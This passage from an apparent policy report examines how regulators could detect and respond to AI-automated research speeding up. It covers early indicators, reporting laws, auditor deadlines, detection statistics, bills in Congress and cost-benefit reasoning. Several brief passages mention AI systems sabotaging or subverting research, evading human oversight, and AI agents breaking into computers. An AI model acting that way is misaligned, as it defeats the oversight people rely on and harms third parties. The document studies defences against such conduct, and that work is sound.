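| | Trials that compare AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Expensive, and the result depends on who takes part |
| | Lists of what AI may do without human approval | A company may grant a permission and hardly use it |
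| As AI takes over the work | Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| | How researchers spend their time | Also shifts when the company changes its priorities |
| | How the company divides compute between research activities | Someone has to classify every use |
| | Compute as a share of research spending | Rises whenever a company buys more chips |
| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff may understate it |
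| Once progress speeds up | Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Mixes better methods with gains from larger training runs |
| Probably last | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Also depends on funding and the job market |

The permission lists may be the most useful measure for the effort they take. A company normally has to give AI systems permission before they can start training runs or change shared code without review, so the list should change before the work does. Compiling one takes some effort because permissions differ between teams, but it requires no experiment.

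Spending is much easier to misread. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on compute for research and $1 billion on researchers, so compute makes up 75 per cent of the total. If new investment lets it double its compute budget, the share rises to 86 per cent even though AI does no more of the work than before. Figures on AI use have a similar problem. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's count of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, and add that OpenAI acknowledged the confounding effect of extra compute in its report.

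It is therefore safer to read several indicators together. If, within the same six months, test scores rise, researchers spend more of the day checking AI output, and compute shifts to internal agents, a surge in chip purchases is a poor explanation for all three.

The other four indicators concern supervision. They cover how often a company's monitoring catches an AI system that testers have told to sabotage research, how models behave in tests for misalignment, how many defects turn up in AI-generated work, and how often AI systems have actually tried to subvert research. These figures are useful mainly for judging whether the company could control a take-off, rather than how close one is. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would be especially worried if defects became more common while AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions.

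Nobody has settled what action any of these numbers should prompt. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such metrics, but neither has proposed values that would trigger limits. Anthropic's safety policy does set a threshold for the overall pace of progress, but that pace is a later signal than most of those in the table.

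Some of the most useful figures are also commercially sensitive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but hide the event a regulator is looking for. If one of six equally large companies tripled its pace while the others stayed the same, the industry average would rise by only a third.

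### What the law makes companies report

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how AI rules, as of January 2026, treat internal deployment (a developer's use of its own systems inside the company). The main rules are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, which sets out how signatories can meet their AI Act duties for general-purpose models.

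| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reports on internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | Same | High-level description of safety procedures; detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
| Updates in between | When the company's own criteria require them | Same | When capabilities change materially, in the company's judgement |
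| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required over the model's whole life, released or not |

Both state laws shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A developer must review its assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. If ten researchers each direct a thousand agents, their use might count as extensive when measured by the number of agents but not by the number of people.

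New York makes large developers register and renew every two years, so officials at least know whom to ask. California has no register, but its law protects employees who report dangers, and New York's does not.

In Europe, the first dispute might be over whether the AI Act applies at all, because it exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper argue that a company using a model for its own commercial research has already put it into service, so the Act would cover it. Their reading is plausible but untested.

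Timing is a problem under all three. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily in February with further training and new tools. By March it may be far more capable, even though the company never considered any single change large enough to report. The company might mention the result in its next quarterly summary, but the state laws don't require the underlying test data and give officials no independent way to check what the company writes.

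For detecting a take-off, the more serious gap is in what companies must report. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't cover internal AI research adequately or don't specify which indicators to report. If a company's research became three times as fast without an accident, the company would have no incident to report, and it could discuss catastrophic risks in its quarterly summary without disclosing how fast its research was moving.

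Federal rules don't fill the gap. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), President Trump's June order covers voluntary disclosure before public release. A 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper point out that officials would first have to know which company to ask, and that its enforcement applies only to systems that leave the developer's custody.

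Chan and colleagues want companies to give governments and auditors standardised reports that include how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They also suggest placing outside auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants. On-site oversight would probably help more with early warning than making the reports monthly, because someone with live access can follow up a strange figure the same day.

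### The deadline for hiring auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the plan's focus as independent audits and internal controls. The plan had no dates until December, when the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of its subsidiary xAI, agreed on the following, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

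| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding", and Stan notes that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks of access and another week to publish. An auditor who started on 31 December and worked at that speed would report in late March 2027. An audit of a company that had never let outsiders in might take longer.

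For early detection, the terms of an auditor's contract with an AI company matter more than the auditor's first report. An auditor who sees the figures every week and may take them to the government without the company's consent could notice an acceleration between quarterly summaries, but one who visits once a year and whose findings the company can redact, as Anthropic redacted METR's, probably could not.

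### How long it takes to be sure

Even a regulator who had all the data and saw every improvement as it happened could not immediately tell accelerating progress from steady progress. The average wait between improvements stays the same when progress is steady and shrinks when it accelerates, but individual waits vary so much by chance that the two look alike at first. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements it would take to distinguish them.

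If each improvement doubles software quality, the parameters from Chan and colleagues' example give an average wait of 4.5 months before the first improvement and another 3.4 months before the second. But a wait that averages 4.5 months can easily last one week or 13 months, so a short second wait is almost no evidence of acceleration.

The evidence builds up faster later on, as the two patterns move further apart. Let ℓ be the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the rate at which improvements arrive. After n improvements, the strength of the evidence is roughly proportional to ℓ²n³, so twice as many improvements give eight times as much evidence. If the regulator accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of missing a real acceleration, the approximate formula for small steps is

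n³ = 32.5 ÷ ℓ².

For doublings, ℓ is 0.27 and n is 7.6, so the regulator would need about eight doublings, with roughly an eighth of the expected time left. But doublings are not small steps, and Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives nine, because the error after eight is still 6.4 per cent. After nine, only 8.8 per cent of the expected time remains. The table gives exact results for improvements of different sizes, with times in months.

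| Effect of each improvement on software quality | Improvements needed | Average time until the regulator can decide | Average time left | Time left in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| Raises it by 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

If progress consists of many small steps, the regulator can be fairly sure within seven months and still has most of a year to act. If it comes in doublings, the regulator becomes sure only once progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The result does favour detailed records, because an outsider who sees only finished models has a coarser version of the company's own record and can't detect the start any better from it.

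Li and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. Their observer knows the original pace, how strong any acceleration would be, and that it would have begun with the first recorded improvement. They suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who didn't know the original pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. For doublings, that would leave two or three weeks. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no test with a fixed number of observations would be reliable.

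METR reported the doubled pace at Anthropic about thirteen months after the date from which it measured the change, although it had access to the internal data for less than three of those months.

The observer in the model sees only when improvements arrive, but a real regulator can also use surveys, permission lists and compute records to see whether AI is taking over the work that would cause an acceleration. Li and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to someone with that kind of extra information. This is the main reason to collect the indicators that change early, even though each is weaker evidence than a measured change in pace.

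### False alarms

Li and colleagues' observer makes only one decision, but a regulator would have to keep checking. If each check had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the checks were independent, quarterly checks of one company over five years would have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. With six companies, the regulator should expect about six false alarms over the same period.

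A stricter test would give fewer false alarms but take longer. To keep the chance of any false alarm over twenty checks at 5 per cent, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26 per cent. If the chance of missing an acceleration is still 5 per cent, the test would need nearly two more doublings by the same small-step approximation, or about a third of the time left.

False alarms also matter because the real event is rare. Suppose, for example, that the chance of an explosion beginning in a given quarter is 2 per cent, and that a test catches 95 per cent of real cases and has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. After an alarm, the chance that an explosion has begun would be only 28 per cent. That would be a weak reason to halt a company's research but a good reason to send in auditors promptly. If a second indicator with the same error rates but independent errors also gave an alarm,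 the probability would rise to 88 per cent. Two indicators that rise for different reasons would be worth much more than ten that all rise when a company buys chips.

Some alarms would detect a real acceleration that turned out to be temporary. Regulators also have to expect companies to respond to the measurements. If reporting that AI played a large part in important decisions brought costly duties, managers would have a reason to record those decisions as human ones. Computer logs are harder to adjust this way than survey answers.

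### How much time a response needs

In Li and colleagues' model, with improvements that double software quality, there is a 95 per cent chance that the time left is at least 2.15 times the current doubling time. To have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time, a response that takes 12 months must therefore start while the doubling time is at least 5.6 months (12 ÷ 2.15). But software progress already doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. If the doubling time were 4.5 months when full automation arrived, a response would have to be ready within 9.7 months to have the same chance.

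Legislation usually takes longer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act, one of the main proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI, would take 18 months to start. In the EU, an amendment has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is nearly 80 months after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

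The last column of the table applies the model to a response that starts on the day of full automation, when the doubling time is 4.5 months.

| Response | Time it takes | Shortest doubling time at which it can safely start | Chance that it is ready in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit like METR's, without the write-up | 2.5 months | 1.2 months | over 99% |
| Objection period for a new EU compute threshold | 3 months | 1.4 months | over 99% |
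| A 12-month programme | 12 months | 5.6 months | 86% |
| Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act, once passed | 18 months | 8.4 months | 50% |
| EU duties for high-risk AI, from proposal to the earlier date | about 80 months | 37 months | almost zero |

These chances are too high in one respect, because they count a measure as "in time" if it takes effect before the equation reaches infinity. A regulator would want the measure in force before progress became ten times as fast, and to be 95 per cent sure of that, the measure would have to be ready in about eight months rather than 9.7. The chances may be too low in another respect, because the model leaves out training runs and other delays between an improvement and its use, which could add a year or more. The model also treats the parameters as known.

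A regulator who waits for statistical proof is in a much worse position. If progress comes in doublings, the proof arrives with an average of 1.7 months left, and even an eleven-week audit would finish in time in only about 9 per cent of cases. If progress comes in steps of 1 per cent, the regulator would have time for the audit and for a new compute threshold, but still not for a 12-month programme. After the proof, the regulator could use only powers and staff that were already in place or nearly in place.

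Work on slow measures therefore has to start before there is anything to detect. Suppose full automation arrives in July 2027, in line with the forecast of mid-2027. If Congress had passed the SAFE AI Act that January, most of its measures would start twelve months after full automation, and in the model they would have an 86 per cent chance of being in time. If Congress passed it in July, the chance would be 50 per cent. Each month of delay between January and July would lower the chance by about six percentage points.

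## Writing rules that work without a date

Slow measures have to start before anyone can detect a take-off, so a legislature may prefer to leave the date out of the law. The law can set a condition that brings a rule into force, set a limit that always applies, or give officials a power they can use at any time. Legislators still have to predict something for each option, but it is usually easier to predict than the date.

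| Design | How it works | What someone must still predict |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | A rule takes effect when a stated condition comes true | That the condition will come true before the danger arrives |
| Growth limit | Developers may not improve AI faster than a set pace | Which pace is safe |
| Standing supervision | Officials work inside companies and can pause research | Which companies matter, and how many officials the work needs |
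| Emergency power | A minister or agency can stop a model or project for a short time | What an emergency will look like |
| Radical Optionality | A government builds up staff and knowledge now and regulates later | That it will have time to act once the danger is clear |
| Liability and insurance | Developers pay for the harm they cause | That they will be able to pay |
| International agreement | Countries accept the same limits and check on one another | That inspectors will catch a violation before it pays off |

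### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
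|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Federal safety standards, with tests before internal use or release | Approval before release | No binding federal standards |
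| Limits on the pace of progress | The regulator may require them | None | None |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Representative Sara Jacobs. The bill's biggest advantage in a fast take-off is that it covers internal use. MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law, probably with the same gap on internal use.

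The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's leaked draft used the same numbers but also required the harm to be imminent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the July text let developers decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. The revised bill would let the government block such a release.

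### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a company or government decides in advance what it will do if a stated condition is met. Winter and Bullock recommend this kind of rule because it takes effect only when needed. Its drafter doesn't have to know when AI progress will speed up, but does have to choose a condition that will be met early enough and a response that will still work at that point.

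Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's uncertain estimates from five days earlier are consistent with this, because they imply that AI's contribution was still short of a doubling.

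Confirming that progress has doubled in speed takes time. In the example from Chan and colleagues, progress becomes twice as fast about nine and a half months after full automation, and ten times as fast seven and a half months later. If the company needs three months of data to confirm the doubling, it has four or five months left before progress is ten times as fast. If the rule instead applied as soon as the company expected a doubling within six months, and the forecast was right, it would take effect about three and a half months after full automation and leave more than thirteen months.

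A rule based on expectations still depends on a forecast, and the company making the forecast is the one the rule would restrict. An auditor with the right data can check whether progress has doubled, but it is much harder to check what managers sincerely expected. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose a slightly lower forecast. In Anthropic's case, the expectation test led to more caution, because the company could accept that it had met the threshold without first settling whether the present speed-up was 1.7 or 2.1.

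A law could use both tests. An expected doubling might be enough to trigger light duties, such as admitting auditors, while restrictions on research would require an observed one. The law could also require each developer to file a numerical forecast every quarter. Officials couldn't prove that a forecast of 1.3 was dishonest, but if the result turned out to be 2.5, they would know not to rely on that developer's next forecast. A voluntary policy gives less protection than a law, because the company can rewrite it.

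### Limits on how fast AI may improve

The SAFE AI Act would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, to hold developers to limits on capability growth or on the inputs to AI development. Chan and colleagues also want policymakers to consider limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. A growth limit already applies when a take-off begins, so nobody has to notice that it has begun. The regulator still has to decide how fast capabilities may grow and how to measure that growth.

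METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate for the measure, since its growth rate is fairly reliable. A limit that only prevented acceleration would still allow today's tenfold growth each year. At that rate, the time horizon of public models would grow from 27 hours to 270 (nearly seven working weeks) in one year and to 2,700 in two. CAISI would have to pay skilled people to attempt tasks of that length, and the longest would take them more than a working year.

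Developers could also make growth look slower than it was:

- They could test this year's model with good tools and next year's with poor ones. On ARC-AGI-3, a different set-up moved the same model's score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent.
- They could collect a year's worth of improvements without combining them in one model. They would stay within the limit all year and could then make the whole jump in a few weeks.

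The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. A growth limit that relied on the same evaluations would be easy to evade. CAISI would need its own secret tests and access to unfinished models.

Inputs are easier to measure, but limiting the wrong one would achieve nothing. In Chan and colleagues' example, the stock of chips is already fixed, so a freeze on new chips wouldn't slow progress. To keep progress at a constant pace, the regulator would have to reduce the computing power that runs AI researchers every time software quality doubled. In the feedback equation, the share of that computing power that could stay in use after each doubling is 2^(1/r − 1), where r is the returns ratio.

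| Returns ratio, r | Cut needed at each doubling |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | none |
| 1.2 | 11% |
| 1.39 | 18% |
| 2 | 29% |

With r at 1.39, less than a fifth of the original computing power would still be running AI researchers after nine doublings. The equation leaves out the compute for experiments, so these figures are rough. But the size of the cut depends only on r, so estimates of r are more useful here than for forecasting a date.

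The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this, together with the growth limits, would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. If people had to keep doing part of the work at their own speed, that would also limit how fast the research could go. The effect depends heavily on what counts as meaningful oversight, since a researcher who approves 1,000 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day spends about 29 seconds on each, on average.

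### Officials inside the company

Standing supervision needs the least foresight of these designs, because inspectors can react to what they find. Chan and colleagues mention the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks, as one model. They also suggest that governments work with AI companies and data centre operators on ways to pause particular research workloads. Pausing a workload would be much less drastic than closing a data centre that also serves customers.

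Someone would have to know which workload to pause. An AI agent that writes training code for its own developer looks much like one that writes code for a customer, and both may run on the same chips. It could be possible to distinguish them using the developer's records, so a law might require developers to label research workloads well before anyone needs to pause one.

Inspectors also need a line between ordinary AI-assisted research and research that calls for extra precautions. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, examines how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. An inspector can check a configuration without knowing how fast AI is improving.

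A hypothetical rule might place no restrictions on an AI system that writes code for people to review. It might require a network without internet access for a system that chooses experiments, trains its successor and deploys it without anyone's approval. Chan and colleagues list such isolated networks among their options. A company could evade the rule by having an employee approve every step without reading it, but on-site inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing.

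The main prediction is about staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal because a testing requirement has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, so the same effort at five companies would take about a dozen people. But METR was mainly measuring the pace of progress. Testing each model before internal use would take far more people, and the number of models might rise just as the inspectors became busiest.

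MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to independent organisations. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which backed the July version of FRONTIER, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of verifiers would work better. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Competition might also favour lenient verifiers if companies could choose among them. If a take-off might come within two or three years, government evaluators are probably the better choice, since Americans for Responsible Innovation expects a private market to take years to set up.

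Two smaller proposals would at least help officials decide where to send inspectors. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation under which companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

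### Emergency powers that expire

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If a take-off began in that period, the government would have little besides this emergency power. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* describes an earlier model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that also included emergency powers against imminent AI threats.

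Words such as "imminent" and "immediate" could make these powers unusable until very late. A law could instead make the powers easier to use but short-lived. In American courts, for example, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

An expiry date means little if the person who used the power can renew it alone. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and later presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Under Britain's stricter Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and after seven days if Parliament hasn't approved them. For AI, an order also has to last long enough for officials to learn something. METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment inside Anthropic, so a 14-day order would expire long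 before similar work was finished, but a 90-day order would just cover it.

Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because governments might abuse them. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government punished a company over a contract negotiation by using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. Yet a government might want the same powers in a real emergency. Chan and colleagues, who favour more intervention, warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Requiring the same order for every developer that meets a published condition would make this harder, though officials could still write the condition to suit one company.

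### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost unlimited money on preparing to regulate AI. If AI changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, they say, even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the expense. They also want to avoid seriously harming innovation.

Most of the measures are useful whether or not a take-off comes:

- Whistleblower protection for anyone at an AI company who reports a serious danger to the government. California's SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks.
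- A "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call in during an emergency.
- Legal definitions that an agency can update. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a state-of-the-art system.

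The July version of FRONTIER handled that last problem differently, by tying coverage to a company's spending on AI research and development, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. This should last longer than a threshold based on training costs, because a company that finds a cheaper way to train models doesn't usually cut its research budget.

Keeping options open is also a reason to keep state laws until something replaces them. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden state laws at once, years before the federal system of private assessors was ready. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) made a similar objection to the Great American AI Act, an earlier and broader draft. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

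The weak point of Radical Optionality is the time between seeing the danger and having to act. Winter and Bullock expect governments to respond if it becomes clear that they must, but their evidence suggests that Congress would struggle. They note that it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, FRONTIER took seven weeks to go from discussion draft to bill, which was fast for Congress, and the bill still had to pass.

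Winter and Bullock would partly solve this by giving agencies flexible authority in advance, though they acknowledge that recent Supreme Court decisions limit how much Congress can delegate. Their strategy is a good foundation for almost any of the other designs, but on its own it could leave a government in a fast take-off with excellent information and no legal power to act on it.

### Liability and insurance

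Liability rules require the least prediction from officials, because developers have to predict the harm themselves. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a company's AI agents broke into a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital could claim damages even if nobody at the company had intended the attack.

The incentive weakens once the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though it would be worth four times its cost to everyone else. If the harm included human extinction or a seizure of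 power, there might be no court left to award damages.

Compulsory insurance would help with smaller harms. An insurer that had to pay for break-ins by AI agents would want to inspect the developer's security and could charge careless companies more. But insurers set prices largely from past claims, and there are none for a take-off. They also cap what they will pay. American nuclear operators have to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together cover roughly $16 billion per accident. Congress would decide how to handle any damage beyond that.

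The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money, but the court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. The proposal also works only if smaller accidents come first and leave enough time for a trial.

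The Institute for Security and Technology reads OpenAI's proposal as relying on liability for severe harms to give its other obligations consequences. But the proposal states liability only as a principle. The work of turning that principle into a usable standard is unfinished, and the institute considers it decisive. Liability is worth having for ordinary accidents, but a legislature shouldn't rely on it to prevent the worst outcomes of a fast take-off.

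### International agreements

A national limit is hard to keep if other countries don't have one. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, so some of the people an agreement would restrict want the tools to make one possible.

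On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The plan doesn't depend on a forecast of when AI will reach a particular level, but negotiations take time. If full automation came in the middle of 2027 and countries reached agreement at the end of that year, the compact would start about six months into the take-off.

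Agreeing on principles would also be much easier than verifying compliance. Inspectors can count chips and visit large data centres, but it is harder to tell what the chips are doing, and as software improves, a violator needs fewer of them. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing verification tools now, before there is an agreement to verify. In the meantime, they suggest that countries share information about incidents and develop norms for reporting early warning signs.

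The frequency of inspections matters as much as their quality. Suppose all parties agree to keep AI progress at today's pace, and one secretly works ten times as fast. With inspections every three months, it could gain a lead of up to 27 months before anyone caught it. With yearly inspections, the lead could reach nine years. Yearly inspections might be enough for a technology that takes decades to build, but they would be nearly useless for AI advancing this fast.

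### A sample clause

A single clause can set a trigger, provide for inspectors, and grant a temporary power to slow research. This one is written for an agency that already has staff and a fixed set of tests.

> 1. Each month, the agency shall test a covered developer's strongest models, including unreleased ones. It shall compare the developer's progress over the past three months with the developer's average three-month progress in the year before this Act passed.
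> 2. If progress is at least 1.5 times that average, the developer shall admit the agency's inspectors within seven days.
> 3. If progress is at least twice that average, and the inspectors find that AI systems caused most of the increase, the agency may order the developer to reduce the computing power it uses to run AI systems that do AI research.
> 4. The order expires after 90 days unless a court approves its renewal. The developer may appeal at once but shall obey the order during the appeal.

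Chan and colleagues' example illustrates the fast case, with progress at its average pace on the day of full automation. The monthly test first shows 1.5 times that pace in month 10, and inspectors move in. It first shows twice that pace in month 13. If the agency needs two weeks to issue an order, the order arrives about three and a half months before progress reaches ten times that pace.

By then, software is already about 24 times as good as at the start. Progress is 3.5 times as fast as before, but the latest test shows only 2.25 times because it averages over three months of acceleration. With the same parameters, the developer would have to cut the computing power for AI researchers by about a third to bring progress back to twice its earlier speed, and by another 18 per cent each time software quality doubled again. The clause therefore gives the agency time to act, but little time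 to correct mistakes.

In a slow case, the pace of progress might rise by 20 per cent a year. Inspectors would arrive after a little over two years, and the agency could issue an order after nearly four. Congress would have plenty of time in between to replace the clause with something better. It would be a mistake for Congress to update the comparison year every two years to avoid restricting ordinary growth. Progress would then never be more than 1.44 times as fast as in the latest comparison year, so the inspectors would never come.

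The choice of comparison year matters from the start, because Anthropic might already meet the numerical condition for an order if the clause used METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025.

The clause's biggest weakness is false alarms. Suppose a developer makes steady progress but finishes one new model every six months. Each model brings six months of progress at once, so the three-month measure alternates between zero and double. This would trigger two needless inspections a year, although no order would follow because inspectors wouldn't find the AI-driven increase that an order requires. Measuring over six months instead would remove this false alarm. In the fast case, it would delay each stage by one month and leave about two and a half months before progress became ten times as fast. That delay is reasonable if it means people will take the clause seriously when it does apply.

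A single excellent discovery could cause a false alarm that is harder to recognize. If AI systems found a method that suddenly made software four times as good, and progress then returned to its old pace, the six-month measure would show 2.5 times the average. AI would have caused the increase, so the agency could order a cut even though no explosion had begun. Inspectors might suspect that the jump wouldn't be repeated, but they couldn't be sure for some months. The company would lose part of its research for up to 90 days, and the agency would then have to persuade a court that the acceleration was continuing.

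## Weighing action too early against action too late

Legislators have to weigh a small, fairly certain loss against an enormous one that may never happen. A needless order under the sample clause would delay a company's research and any public benefit from it. Without such a clause, the harm could be far greater, but only if a fast take-off happens and goes badly.

### What a cost-benefit calculation needs

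The calculation needs four numbers: the cost of the precaution, the probability of the disaster, the loss it would cause, and the share of that loss the precaution would prevent. The figures in this example are invented and could be in billions of dollars.

Suppose a precaution costs 100 and would halve the loss from a disaster that would otherwise cost 10,000. It saves 5,000 if the disaster happens and nothing if it doesn't, so it is worth taking if the probability of disaster is above 100/5,000, or 2 per cent.

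| Size of the loss | Saving if the disaster comes | Probability above which the precaution is worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

The share of the loss averted matters just as much. A precaution that averted only 5 per cent of the 10,000 would also need a probability above 20 per cent. If the precaution was equally likely to halve the loss or increase it by a quarter, it would avert an eighth on average and would need a probability above 8 per cent.

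The same method can show how much to spend. Suppose each 100 spent halves the remaining expected loss. At a probability of 5 per cent, the expected loss starts at 500. The first 100 saves 250 and the second saves 125, but a third would save only about 63, which is less than it costs, so the regulator should stop at 200. At 20 per cent, the expected loss starts at 2,000 and the regulator should stop at 400. Because quadrupling the probability only doubles the justified spending, people who disagree a lot about the risk may disagree less about the budget.

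The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a well-funded CAISI would reduce that loss by 1 per cent (both figures are invented), $84 million a year is worth spending if the annual chance of a catastrophe is above 0.084 per cent, or about 1 in 1,200.

### Why experts' probabilities differ a hundredfold

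In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them debate it for weeks. Afterwards, the median member of the worried group gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similar collapse) by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.12 per cent. On the sceptic's estimate, the precaution isn't worth taking in any row of the table, while on the worried forecaster's it is worth taking in two rows and breaks even in the third. A good part of the disagreement was about speed, because the groups were much closer on the next thousand years. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over that period, the worried group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent.

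Gaps this wide can come from fairly ordinary differences of opinion. Suppose a disaster requires five things: AI research becomes fully automated soon, progress then explodes, the developer loses control, nobody regains it in time, and the damage is catastrophic. Someone who gives each step a 75 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 24 per cent overall, while someone who gives each step 30 per cent gets 0.24 per cent.

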